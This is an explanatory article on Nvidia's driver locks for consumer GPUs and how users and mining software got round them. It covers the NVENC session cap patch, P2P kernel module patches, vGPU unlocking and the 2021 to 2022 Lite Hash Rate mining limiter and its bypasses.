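The 2021 concession probably did little to reduce demand for vgpu_unlock, though nobody seems to have counted users before and after. People who wanted only one guest already had a simpler workaround than Johansson's tool, and the change did nothing for those who wanted several. In *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum cited the concession and asked whether vGPU might follow, at least without official support. The reply was that vGPU was a licensed product with its own software and support, and would probably never come to consumer cards. *DualCoder/vgpu_unlock issues and pull requests*, Ecosyste.ms'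 record of the project's issue list, includes a later request for RTX 4090 support.

### Checking a similar lock

A lock like this may test the product's name or the card's ability to do the work. Running the restricted function under a supported name can show which, as it did with the Kepler conversions. On Turing cards the virtual machines worked, so Nvidia had withheld only the name. On the RTX 3090 the same test caused a crash, which suggests that something on the card is missing or disabled. A vendor's statement that the check is encrypted does not show which kind of lock it is, because the encrypted data may be only another copy of the name.

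How well a check works also depends on who controls the computer that runs it. A company that owns its servers controls the host, the guests and the local licence server, and can interfere with a check on any of them. A customer who rents one guest from a cloud provider controls only that guest, and so might tamper with a licence timer inside it but cannot normally alter the host's list of supported cards.

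## Lifting driver limits on video encoding and direct transfers between cards

Nvidia enforces two other GeForce limits in the driver, and owners have removed both. One caps the number of videos a computer can encode at once. The other prevents peer-to-peer transfers (P2P), in which one card writes directly into another's memory. As with vGPU, removing these limits requires only modified software.

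### A cap on encoding sessions

Encoding compresses video for storage or streaming. Since the Kepler generation, Nvidia's GPUs have had a separate encoding circuit, called NVENC, which leaves the rest of the chip free. It can switch between several videos with almost no loss of time, but the driver limits how many a GeForce owner can encode at once. Nvidia's *NVENC Application Note* gives the current limit as 12 simultaneous sessions. On cards Nvidia calls "qualified", such as the Quadro RTX 4000, only the encoder's speed and available memory limit the number.

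The cap applies to the whole computer, so adding a second GeForce card provides another encoder but no more sessions. In Nvidia's example, three GeForce cards share 12 sessions, while a Quadro in the same machine runs as many as its hardware can handle. The cap hardly matters to a gamer who streams one game, but it does to companies that convert video for many viewers and to people who run a home media server such as Plex, which may have to re-encode a film for each person watching.

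Nvidia's speed figures show how much encoding capacity the cap leaves unused. The table uses Nvidia's results for an RTX 3090 encoding 1080p video in the common H.264 format. The last column divides them by 30, the frame rate of an ordinary video.

| Encoder setting | Frames per second | Videos at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (fastest) | 846 | 28 |
| P3 | 617 | 20 |
| P5 | 266 | 8 |
| P7 (slowest) | 213 | 7 |

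When the RTX 3090 went on sale in September 2020, the driver allowed only three simultaneous encoding sessions. At the P3 setting, owners could therefore use less than a sixth of the encoder's capacity. The present cap of 12 still restricts use at the two faster settings, but at the slower ones the encoder runs out of capacity before it reaches 12 sessions.

On some chips with several encoders, Nvidia also limits how many are enabled, and removing the session cap does not enable the rest. The AD102 die has three encoders. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that Nvidia enabled all three on the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card but only two on the RTX 4090.

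### The encoder patch

The best-known unlock is a free patch that keylase describes in *nvidia-patch*. It alters the driver library that programs call to encode video, leaves the card unchanged, and saves the original library so that the owner can restore it. People were already asking the project to support new drivers in spring 2019, according to the dates in Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*. The first public unlock came no later than that and may have come well before.

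The patch restores nearly everything the cap blocked, because the hardware already had the capacity. In the discussion under btarunr's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3*, one member wrote that people had long been running eight streams at once on patched Plex servers. Owners of patched cards can still run into other limits. One user complained of getting only nine sessions on an RTX 3060, and another reported a kernel crash after running 16 encoding processes. In *Question*, gogito combined the patch with a vGPU unlock and could not start an eighth process. The error message cited a lack of memory, although a single large job could use all the memory assigned to the virtual machine. None of these reports establishes the cause.

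Each driver release needs its own version of the patch. According to illnyang's *Future-proof NvENC & NvFBC patcher*, the patch searches for a fixed pattern in the compiled library, and Nvidia can change that pattern by releasing a new driver. gogito's patch accepted driver 550.163.01 but refused 550.163.02 because that version was not on its list. When users asked for support for drivers 550.127.08 and 550.142 around the end of 2024, a volunteer submitted the changes six to eight days later, so most owners could wait about a week before updating.

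### Nvidia raises the cap

Nvidia has raised the limit four times since 2020:

| Reported | Old cap | New cap |
|---|---|---|
| About June 2020 | 2 | 3 |
| March 2023 | 3 | 5 |
| January 2024 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 12 |

Nvidia did not announce at least three of these increases, so their dates depend on when someone noticed them. btarunr compared Nvidia's table of supported cards with a copy saved two weeks earlier, which still listed a limit of two. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* linked the 2023 increase to driver 531.41. The January 2024 date is the least certain because it comes from a Wikipedia passage quoted in a forum thread, *Nvidia GeForce GPUs now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (2024).

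The latest increase is better documented. Kayo33 (2025), in *Number of NVENC sessions*, noticed the new limit on Nvidia's website on 17 December. The makers of vMix, a live video production program, then ran 12 encodes on an RTX 5070. Their *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* traced the change to driver 591.44, whose release notes did not mention it.

Users have offered two explanations. In the 2024 thread, some thought Nvidia had given up trying to stop the patch. A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* pointed to Intel's cheaper cards, which had no such cap. Nvidia has not confirmed either, and both may have played a part. The patch had already made the cap less useful to Nvidia, and a rival without one gave buyers a reason to switch. According to TechSpot, the 2023 increase left some professional cards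 with a lower limit than GeForce cards, at three sessions compared with five.

### Moving data between cards

P2P matters when a program spreads its work over several cards. If a language model is too large for one card's memory, its operator may split every layer between two cards. Each card computes part of the layer's result, and the cards must combine the parts before continuing. With P2P, a card sends its part directly to the other over PCIe, the connection between the cards and the rest of the computer. Otherwise, the data goes through the computer's main memory, which usually takes longer.

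The amount of data the cards exchange depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes at once. Suppose a layer produces 5,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each. When the model writes its answer one token at a time, each exchange carries about 10 kilobytes, and the delay in starting the transfer may matter more than the connection's speed. When it reads an 8,000-token prompt all at once, an exchange carries about 80 megabytes, and speed matters much more. In training, each card often holds a full copy of the model instead and processes its own examples, and the cards then average their corrections to the whole model.

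Owners who bought several RTX 4090s for this kind of work soon found that programs hung or returned wrong results, as they described in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Nvidia replied that "Peer to Peer is not supported on 4090", according to a quotation in *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*. The company said its drivers had wrongly reported that the card supported it, and that future versions would stop doing so. One user found that driver 525.105.17 fixed the hangs and errors, so training on two cards worked, though without peer-to-peer transfers.

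The limit came partly from the hardware. Ivan04012025 quoted an explanation on GitHub that the older method of P2P relied on a hardware mailbox, from a time when other devices could reach only a small part of a card's memory at once. On the RTX 4090 that mailbox is missing or disabled. Early drivers used it anyway, so the copies went to the wrong place and could crash the computer. But every RTX 4090 and some RTX 3090s have a large BAR, a window through which other devices can address much more of the card's memory. Another GPU can write through this window without the mailbox, so the hardware could support P2P, but Nvidia's driver did not use the window for this on GeForce cards.

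### Open source code and the P2P patch

In May 2022, five months before the RTX 4090 went on sale, Nvidia published the source code of its driver's Linux kernel modules but kept the firmware and many of the libraries closed. The licence allows anyone to modify the published code and distribute the result. Johansson had to work out how a compiled driver checked for vGPU support, but a programmer who wanted to enable P2P could read how the driver set up transfers, change the code and compile a new module.

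tiny corp, which develops the AI software tinygrad and sells computers built around gaming cards, did this in 2024. Its patch makes the driver use the large BAR for P2P on the RTX 4090. Some accounts date the patch to June, but that is too late. The issue list of tinygrad's *open-gpu-kernel-modules* includes a report from 15 April 2024 by someone who had run into memory errors with RTX 3090s. The patch was therefore public by mid-April, about 18 months after the RTX 4090 went on sale.

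Nvidia kept the same policy for the next generation. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a discussion from about March 2025, an Nvidia representative wrote that the RTX 50 series did not support P2P and directed buyers to the company's professional and data centre cards. Another participant pointed to tiny corp's project but said it did not yet cover the RTX 50 series. Other developers have since extended the work, and by 2026 a fork associated with the developer aikitoria provided P2P between two RTX 5090s.

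The owner who started that discussion could not run a language model on two cards. A new version of NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, solved the problem without enabling P2P. A failure on several GeForce cards can therefore look like a feature lock when the cause is a software bug.

### What P2P gained

Simple copying shows the largest improvement. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a 2026 test, the patched driver copied data directly between two RTX 5090s at about 14.1 gigabytes per second. That was more than seven times as fast as an earlier copy on the same computer, which went through the processor at about 1.9 gigabytes per second. Speeds depend on the computer as well as the cards. In April 2024, a user of tiny corp's patch complained of getting about 40 gigabytes per second, when the project's example had shown more than 50.

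The same test found a much smaller gain for a language model. The tester ran a model with 27 billion parameters, split across the two cards, and turned P2P on and off while keeping the other settings the same. Logs confirmed that the cards really did use different routes. The changes in output speed were:

| Prompt length | 1 request at a time | 4 requests | 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 tokens | +2.3% | +1.6% | +2.4% |
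| Nominally 8,000 tokens | +3.6% | +3.4% | −1.9% |
| Nominally 32,000 tokens | +4.7% | +3.4% | +4.5% |

The average difference was 2.67%, which could be noise because the tester measured each combination only once. An earlier test of programming tasks on the same computer, repeated several times, ran 5 to 7% slower with P2P. That test used different settings, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that P2P makes little difference to this kind of work on two cards and can slow it down.

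Making copies between cards seven times as fast can speed up a whole job by only a few percent, because the cards spend most of their time calculating. If exchanges take up a share s of the running time and become k times as fast, the whole job runs 1/(1 − s + s/k) times as fast. With the copying speeds above, k is about 7.4, so a gain of 2.7% means that exchanges took up only about 3% of the time. Even an instant connection would have added little more. For a gain of 30%, exchanges would have to take up about 27% of the running time.

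This calculation is rough because it assumes that the cards never calculate and exchange data at the same time. It also assumes that small transfers speed up as much as large ones, which is doubtful. The formula cannot produce a slowdown, so it does not explain the earlier one. Perhaps the direct route takes longer to start, which would hurt a model that makes many small exchanges for every token. The average gain was 4.2% with the longest prompts and 2.1% with the shortest, which fits the tester's hypothesis that P2P helps most when the cards exchange a lot of data at once. The tester did not measure the size of the exchanges.

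Other owners have reported gains of 10 to 30%, including one with two RTX 3090s. According to *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, these tests changed several things at once. The RTX 3090 owner had also tuned the software for a type of model that sends each token through only some of its parts, so that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from P2P.

The evidence on training is even weaker, because nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison with a patched card. Owners of unpatched RTX 4090s reported different results in the Nvidia forum thread. One found that a third card barely increased speed over two. Another reported that training language models worked well on four cards, but that training the image model ResNet-50 slowed by about 80% after two minutes, and blamed the missing P2P. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 is small and cards training it exchange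 far less data than cards training a large language model. Loading images slowly from the disk could also have caused the slowdown.

P2P should help training more when the cards exchange a large share of the model's data at every step, and when there are more cards. The limit affected what people considered buying, even without good measurements of its effect. One participant asked Nvidia whether the restriction was permanent, because their company needed to know if it had to buy Quadro cards instead. Another recommended replacing two RTX 4090s with two professional A5500 cards. For buyers like these, the lock may have worked as intended, at least until tiny corp published its patch. People have since also cited the patch as an example in arguments about export controls on AI chips.

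Unlike the encoder patch, the P2P patch carries a risk of unnoticed data corruption. The tester of the two RTX 5090s confirmed that data arrived intact before measuring speed, but earlier work on that computer had found that connecting a display to one of the cards could corrupt the transfers. A missing video stream is obvious, but a language model that receives damaged numbers may keep running and produce worse answers. A company would need to test its own computers before relying on the patch.

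### Keeping a patch working

Every new Nvidia driver replaces the patched files, so even when Nvidia isn't trying to block a patch, someone must adapt it or confirm that it still works. A few volunteers do this for the patch that removes the encoder cap. In *Deletion Request for nvidia-utils-keylase*, tytan652 (2021) wrote that the project no longer had a maintainer. Others kept it going, with one contributor submitting many of the Linux updates and another most of the Windows ones. In early 2025 the main Linux contributor opened an issue titled "New maintainer needed", and abbaccadd0, in *Request to change NVENC repository*, suggested switching to the Windows contributor's own version because the original was slow to update.

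illnyang tried to reduce this work with a tool that analyses the structure of the driver's code instead of looking for a fixed pattern. If the relevant code stays roughly the same, the tool can find it in a driver its author has never seen. For Windows users, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC* describes NVCleanstall, a program for customising driver installations that includes the encoder patch as an option. Version 1.17.0 removed the "experimental" label from it. Owners who use this option need no programming skill, but they still depend on volunteers to keep the patch current.

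Maintaining a P2P fork is easier in one respect, because its developers can see what Nvidia changed in the published code. They still have to port their changes to each new version and test them, and the modified module must match the version of Nvidia's closed libraries. If Nvidia moved the check that allows P2P into signed firmware, developers could no longer enable P2P just by editing the module's source code.

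An owner can avoid all this work by keeping an old driver, since a card that works with one driver does not normally require a newer one. Nvidia cannot take back saved copies, so a driver it released in 2021 without its mining limit remained useful after the company withdrew it. But a new card needs a driver that recognises it, so an old copy will not work with the next generation of cards.

Some people have reasons unrelated to locks for avoiding driver updates. The driver that raised the encoding cap to 12 also ended support for Maxwell and Pascal cards, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), and dropped old encoder settings that some video programs still used. In *Latest Nvidia drivers removes NVENC H.264 encoding options on older video cards*, alp35035 reported losing hardware encoding on three older cards and recommended staying with driver 581.57. Owners who stay with that driver keep the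 cap of eight unless they apply the patch.

Old drivers become harder to use as the software around them changes. On Linux, the driver's kernel modules must match the operating system's kernel, and *Nvidia driver 590.48.01 fails to install on 6.19-rcX kernel* describes users who could not install a recent Nvidia driver on a new kernel without extra work. Someone with one computer can put off updating both the driver and the kernel. A company with many servers also has to consider security fixes, and either delays them or pays someone to adapt and test the patched driver each time.

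## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia introduced a mining limiter with the GeForce RTX 3060 in February 2021. Unlike the limits on encoding and P2P, which each withheld one function, it left every function available and slowed the card only when it was mining Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Writing for Nvidia in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50%. Nvidia said it wanted gamers to get the gaming cards, and it offered miners a separate line of mining cards.

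### Recognising Ethereum by its memory reads

Ethereum miners competed by guessing numbers. To check a guess, the network's Ethash algorithm combined it with a summary of the next block of transactions and used the result to pick a location in a table of more than four gigabytes. The graphics card read 128 bytes there and mixed them into the result, which determined where it read next. After 64 reads, the card had a final number, and the miner won the reward if that number was low enough. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it completes per second.

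Each guess therefore requires 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes from memory and very little arithmetic. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 gigabytes per second, enough for about 44 million guesses per second (44 MH/s). In Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, a card without the mining limit reached just under 42 MH/s, about 95% of that maximum. The testers then lowered the card's power limit to 88% and raised the memory clock from its standard setting of about 7,500 MHz, first by 1,000 MHz (13%) and then by 1,450 MHz (19%). The hash rate rose to just under 48 MH/s and then 50.2 MH/s, about 14% and 20% above the original rate, so memory speed evidently determined nearly all of the card's mining performance.

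Nvidia needed a limit that affected only miners. It could have halved Ethereum mining speed by halving memory bandwidth, for instance by connecting half as many memory chips, and no software could have undone that. But games need fast memory too, so the cut would have hurt gamers about as much as miners and would not have met McAfee's condition for a profitable damaged product.

To slow only mining, Nvidia had to infer the owner's purpose from the card's activity, which is harder than capping a chip for every program. A more sensitive detector misses fewer miners but slows down more gamers. Miners also write the mining software, so they can change the activity patterns the detector checks for.

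Ethereum mining was a fairly easy target for the limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, pointed out that mining consists almost entirely of random memory reads and is limited by memory bandwidth, unlike games and even most other computing. His site, AnandTech, had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

Nvidia never published the detector's rules, and outsiders disagreed about how it slowed a card. TechPowerUp said it lowered the GPU's clock speed, while a participant in *How is Lite Hash Rate LHR of Nvidia implemented*, a discussion among reverse engineers, said it restricted memory accesses. The detector probably responded to a type of memory use that Ethereum shared with a few other coins. Early RTX 3060 owners could mine Ravencoin, whose algorithm mixes more arithmetic into its memory reads, at normal speed. Mining programs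 later added a separate unlock for Ergo, which depends heavily on memory, so the limiter must have slowed Ergo as well.

### The secure handshake and driver 470.05

On 19 February 2021, Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo responded on Twitter to the concern that miners would get around the limit by changing the driver. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that the limit was "not just a driver thing" and that a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" prevented its removal. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. That was true when the card went on sale on 25 February, because every driver that supported the RTX 3060 contained the limit.

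Nvidia did not explain the handshake further. Smith (2021) wrote in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that it relied on signature checks of the VBIOS and the driver. If so, the card would not have run at full speed with an edited driver, so a patch like the one keylase made for the encoder cap would not have worked.

The first reports that the limiter had been broken came almost at once and were wrong. In early March several publications repeated a Twitter account's claim that Chinese miners had defeated it. *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reports that none of the Chinese miners and pool operators The Block asked had seen a method that took the card above 40 MH/s. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reports that some other supposed hacks turned out to show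 cards mining Ravencoin.

Nvidia itself broke the mining limit in the second week of March, when it gave developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a trial driver, version 470.05, that lacked most of it. On 15 March, 18 days after cards with the limit first went on sale, the Japanese site PC Watch reported that this driver and a special VBIOS together restored full speed. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase then found that no special VBIOS was necessary, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia confirms it released a beta driver*.

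On Legit Reviews' test card, changing the driver raised the hash rate from just under 22 MH/s to just under 42. The often repeated figure of 50 MH/s includes the gain from a faster memory clock. Nvidia said a developer driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) concluded that the limit was purely in the driver and that claims of a handshake were empty, but the evidence doesn't support the second conclusion. Driver 470.05 carried Nvidia's genuine signature, so a real handshake would have accepted it. The handshake could establish that a driver came from Nvidia, but not that it contained the limit. Smith's account, in which the security worked as designed and Nvidia's own driver team released a driver without the limit,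 fits the facts better.

Some restrictions survived in the leaked driver. Nvidia said the driver removed the limiter "in some configurations", and Smith mentioned a check on the width of the card's PCIe connection. Gaming computers normally give a graphics card 8 or 16 lanes, while mining computers often hold many cards on one lane each, so the driver was in effect checking for mining machines. Miners responded with dummy plugs, small connectors that imitate a monitor. *New NBMiner Update Reportedly Enables Better Mining Performance For LHR-limited NVIDIA Cards* called these the most prominent bypass of the RTX 3060's limiter. The driver also ran only on Windows, and industrial miners preferred Linux. The leaked driver therefore suited people with a card or two at home better than it suited mining farms.

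### Three versions under one label

Nvidia could not recall the driver, so it changed the cards. In mid-May 2021 it began shipping a revised RTX 3060, and at the end of that month it followed with revised versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, which it had originally sold without a limit. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that boxes and shop listings would mark these three models "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards people already owned kept their full speed. Smith suspected the label was also a legal precaution, because Nvidia was adding a restriction to existing products.

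The revised cards had a new VBIOS that required a minimum driver version, 466.71 for the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080. This kept owners from using drivers that predated the limit. But a version check alone would have allowed 470.05, a driver from March, since 470 is higher than 466. Nvidia probably excluded that driver by changing the chip's ID, since a March driver could not have recognised an ID that Nvidia introduced in May. TechPowerUp had reported that the revised RTX 3060 would use a chip with a new ID, which drivers would use to identify it as a card to limit.

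In early 2022 Nvidia released two more cards with a stricter limiter. It labelled them all simply "LHR", and miners told them apart by numbering the versions:

| Version | Cards | First sale | Highest Ethereum speed before May 2022 | Highest speed from May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original RTX 3060 | February 2021 | 100%, with driver 470.05 | 100% |
| 2 | Revised RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 10 GB; every RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | May 2021 | About 78% | 100% |
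| 3 | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12 GB | January 2022 | 55 to 58% | 90 to 92% |

Each percentage is a share of the speed the card would have had without the limiter. The RTX 3090 is missing because Nvidia never limited it. Smith attributed this to its price of $1,500, which made it less attractive to miners than the cheaper cards.

### Mining just below the threshold

The first public unlock of version 2 was a new release of NebuTech's mining program NBMiner for Windows and Linux, which left the driver and the VBIOS unchanged. It came out on 15 August 2021, according to the program's change log as cited by Wccftech. According to NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.0*, the program mined at about 70% of full speed on LHR cards. Users could choose a target, and NebuTech recommended 68% because it had proved stable on most computers. A higher target gave a higher hash rate but was more likely to trigger the limiter,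 which made the card much slower.

Unikos Hardware's *NBMiner 新版可解鎖 NVIDIA RTX 30 LHR 系列顯卡 ETH 算力約 70%* reports a test by the Hong Kong site HKEPC in which an RTX 3080 Ti mined at 55.07 MH/s with the previous version of NBMiner. With the new version set to a target of 69%, the card reached 72.23 MH/s, which is 31% faster. At 70%, the limiter detected the mining and slowed the card down.

The detector tolerated Ethereum mining up to some level, and NBMiner stayed just under it. The limiter may have needed that tolerance to avoid slowing legitimate programs that read memory in a similar way. NebuTech did not publish how NBMiner disguised or paced its work. A power-saving mode it added later made the card's power consumption fluctuate, which would fit alternating between bursts of mining and pauses.

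The workaround raised mining speed from half to 70% of the unrestricted rate, restoring only 40% of what the lock had removed. But it came less than three months after the revised cards went on sale, and it required just a download.

Other programs soon had similar functions, and their developers spent the following months getting closer to the limiter's threshold. NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.2* could detect that the limiter had slowed a card and restore its speed. *NBMiner v39.3* also lowered its target by a tenth of a percentage point each time the limiter slowed the card. By version 39.6 the default target was 74%. T-Rex, a rival program, instead raised its target automatically for as long as the card remained stable. A later version of T-Rex had an option to raise the target every five minutes and lower it only when the limiter intervened more than once every two hours.

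T-Rex needed about 20 seconds to clear the lock after each detection, so one detection every two hours reduced mining time by only about 0.3%. A miner who gained one percentage point of speed by triggering the limiter that often would still mine more overall.

lolMiner, a third program, treated each card as a separate problem. lolMiner version 1.47, from early 2022, spent its first three or four minutes calibrating itself and continued to learn a card's behaviour for as long as it ran. Its developer asked users to keep clock speeds constant, avoid restarts and leave no monitor connected, because other activity spoiled the measurements. Under these conditions it reached 77 to 78% on cards with ordinary GDDR6 memory and slightly less on those with the faster GDDR6X. On version 3 of the limiter it managed only 55 to 58%, so Nvidia had evidently tightened the threshold. The original RTX 3060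 reached 86% with driver 460.39 or older, which suggests that the detector in the first drivers had also been looser. That mattered on Linux, where 470.05 was no help.

#### Splitting the work between two coins

T-Rex's other method left the Ethereum limit in place and used the rest of the card to mine a second coin. Version 0.24.0, which 2Miners dates to 7 October 2021, mined Ethereum at about 30% of full speed and the second coin at about 70%. According to T-Rex, the second coin could be Ergo, Ravencoin or Conflux. Together, the two used the card's full capacity, so the owner lost only the difference between what the second coin paid and what Ethereum would have paid for the same share.

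The card had to hold both coins' tables in memory at once, and HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* explained that this excluded some cards. Mining Ethereum with Ergo required at least 8 GB. Ethereum with Ravencoin required 8 GB on Linux but 10 GB on Windows, which ruled out the 8 GB RTX 3070 there. T-Rex's developers did not say why Ethereum's share had to drop to 30%, when a card mining only Ethereum could reach 70% undetected. Perhaps the detector also counted part of the second coin's memory traffic.

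This only partly restored Ethereum mining, but miners could use nearly all of the card's mining capacity because they had found another profitable use for the memory besides the one Nvidia had blocked.

#### Nvidia's drivers push back

Nvidia could change the detector with each driver, and it appears to have done so. Windows driver 471.11 already defeated NBMiner's method in August 2021. In December, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress told an investor conference that a full unlock would not be possible, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). She said LHR cards worked only with Nvidia's gaming drivers. By February 2022, newer drivers had brought an RTX 3080 Ti back down to around 60 MH/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*.

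lolMiner 1.47 added support for the 510 series of Linux drivers, which became the recommended choice over older drivers because the partial unlock was more stable with the new series.

### Fake unlockers and the Lapsus$ breach

The first of two full unlocks offered in February 2022 was malware. A GitHub user called Sergey advertised an "RTX LHR v2 Unlocker" that would supposedly modify the VBIOS and, with a special driver from a private server, restore full speed on any card of the generation. Tom's Hardware found it odd that the developer announced a release date of 26 February instead of publishing the tool immediately. The files appeared on 23 February. TechSpot's *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* reported that the program infected PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, and did not change the hash rate. The security company Datto classified it as an information stealer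 in *What is Nvidia RTX-LHR v2 Unlocker and How Does it Work?* and wrote that the miners it targeted had not been fooled.

The second offer came from Lapsus$, a criminal group that did have Nvidia's files. The group said it had broken into the company and stolen about a terabyte of data. It offered to sell a "full LHR V2" bypass, then threatened, in a message that Sophos reproduced, to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia released firmware removing LHR from every 30-series card. Lapsus$ claimed that the limiter harmed gaming as well as mining, but HotHardware said in *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* that it had not heard this from anyone else. The group later demanded that Nvidia also make its graphics drivers open source, according to PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*.

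Nvidia did not remove the limiter. Around 28 February, Lapsus$ published an archive of more than 400,000 files, mostly source code, totaling 75 GB unpacked, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022).

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* went further, stating that the group had used the source code to compile a driver without the limiter, which it first sold for $10 and then offered for $1 million. That account seems to rest on the group's own claims. Nobody appears to have tested the driver in public, and the source code alone would not have been enough if the card checked the driver's signature. The jump in price is another reason to doubt the claim.

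### The full unlock of May 2022

NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, announced on 7 May 2022 that its QuickMiner program fully unlocked LHR cards. At first the unlock worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm, and it excluded the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. Version 2 of the limiter had kept Ethereum mining below full speed for almost a year.

The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the result on an RTX 3080 Ti. As reported in TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, the card ran at 117 MH/s, up from 85 to 88 with the partial unlock. For other models the main evidence is NiceHash's own figures, which Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, lists. They can be compared with the speeds of the same models before Nvidia added the limit, from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs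 Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*:

| Card | Original, never limited | LHR card after the unlock |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 MH/s | About 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3070 | 62 MH/s | About 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 10 GB | 98 MH/s | About 98 MH/s |

These speeds are for tuned cards, usually with the memory clock raised, and a card with poor cooling would not reach them. The unlock failed for some people at first. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions owners of one Zotac RTX 3060 model who saw no improvement.

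Other programs offered a full unlock within days. The mining service Kryptex (2022) added NBMiner's on 8 May, and users of the forum thread *Lhr unlock miners* soon counted four programs that had one. Version 3 of the limiter took a little longer to bypass, and no program seems to have unlocked it fully. NBMiner 41.5 reached 90% on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. lolMiner 1.50 reached about 92% on the 12 GB RTX 3080, although its developer warned that the method sometimes needed a reboot to start. QuickMiner followed with 90%, or about 30 MH/s on the RTX 3050 and 104 MH/s on the 12 GB RTX 3080, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

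#### How the full unlock worked

NiceHash did not explain its method. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia’s RTX 30 LHR GPUs* guessed that NiceHash wanted to keep competitors from copying it, while Mann thought the aim was to make it harder for Nvidia to fix. The other developers published only their programs' requirements, which suggest that the programs no longer evaded the detector but disabled it.

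The new unlocks required administrator rights, which a program needs to interfere with a driver but not to pace its own work. They also depended closely on the driver version. NebuTech's *Releases* shows that NBMiner 41.0 dropped its earlier LHR modes. In lolMiner 1.50, the unlock took effect about 30 seconds after the program started. It worked for all supported algorithms, which suggests that each algorithm no longer needed its own disguise. If a requirement was missing, lolMiner went back to its old method and 79%.

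If this reading of the release notes is correct, the flaw was in the part of the system that ran on the miner's computer, and the signatures were intact. None of the developers has confirmed this reading.

#### Was stolen code involved?

The timing of NiceHash's announcement looks suspicious because Lapsus$ had published Nvidia's source code about ten weeks earlier, and that code could have shown a skilled programmer what triggered the limiter. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* called the nearly simultaneous releases of NBMiner and NiceHash suspicious. It raised the possibility that the teams were talking to each other, or even that Nvidia had helped, but gave no evidence for either idea.

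The stolen material may have helped someone develop the May unlock, but no public evidence links the two or shows that anyone needed the leak. No developer has admitted using it, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the mining programs with the leaked code. The releases could have come close together without the leak, because once NiceHash released a working program, its rivals could run it on their own computers and watch what it did to the driver. They had also been studying the limiter for at least nine months by then.

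#### The end of the limiter

Nvidia fixed the flaw within weeks. According to NebuTech, the unlock stopped working with Windows driver 512.95 and the 515 series on Linux. But NebuTech had meanwhile extended it to older drivers, so miners only had to avoid updating. Awesome Miner's *LHR unlock for nVidia*, a support page for mining software, also told customers not to update.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about four months after the full unlock, and Nvidia dropped the limiter the following month. TechPowerUp reported that driver 522.25 removed it, though the release notes did not mention the change, and that an RTX 3080 Ti ran at 112 MH/s in ethminer, a program with no unlock of its own. PC Gamer covered the removal in an article titled *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

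### Weak points in limits of this kind

Any vendor that limits a product this way will have internal builds like 470.05, because its engineers need to run the product without the limit, if only to measure the limit's effect. Ordinary Nvidia cards ran 470.05 because it carried a signature they accepted. A vendor can reduce the danger by signing internal builds with a separate key that only its test cards accept, or by giving them an expiry date that the card enforces. It can also keep the limit in a part of the chip that no driver can switch off, although engineers would then need special hardware to test without it.

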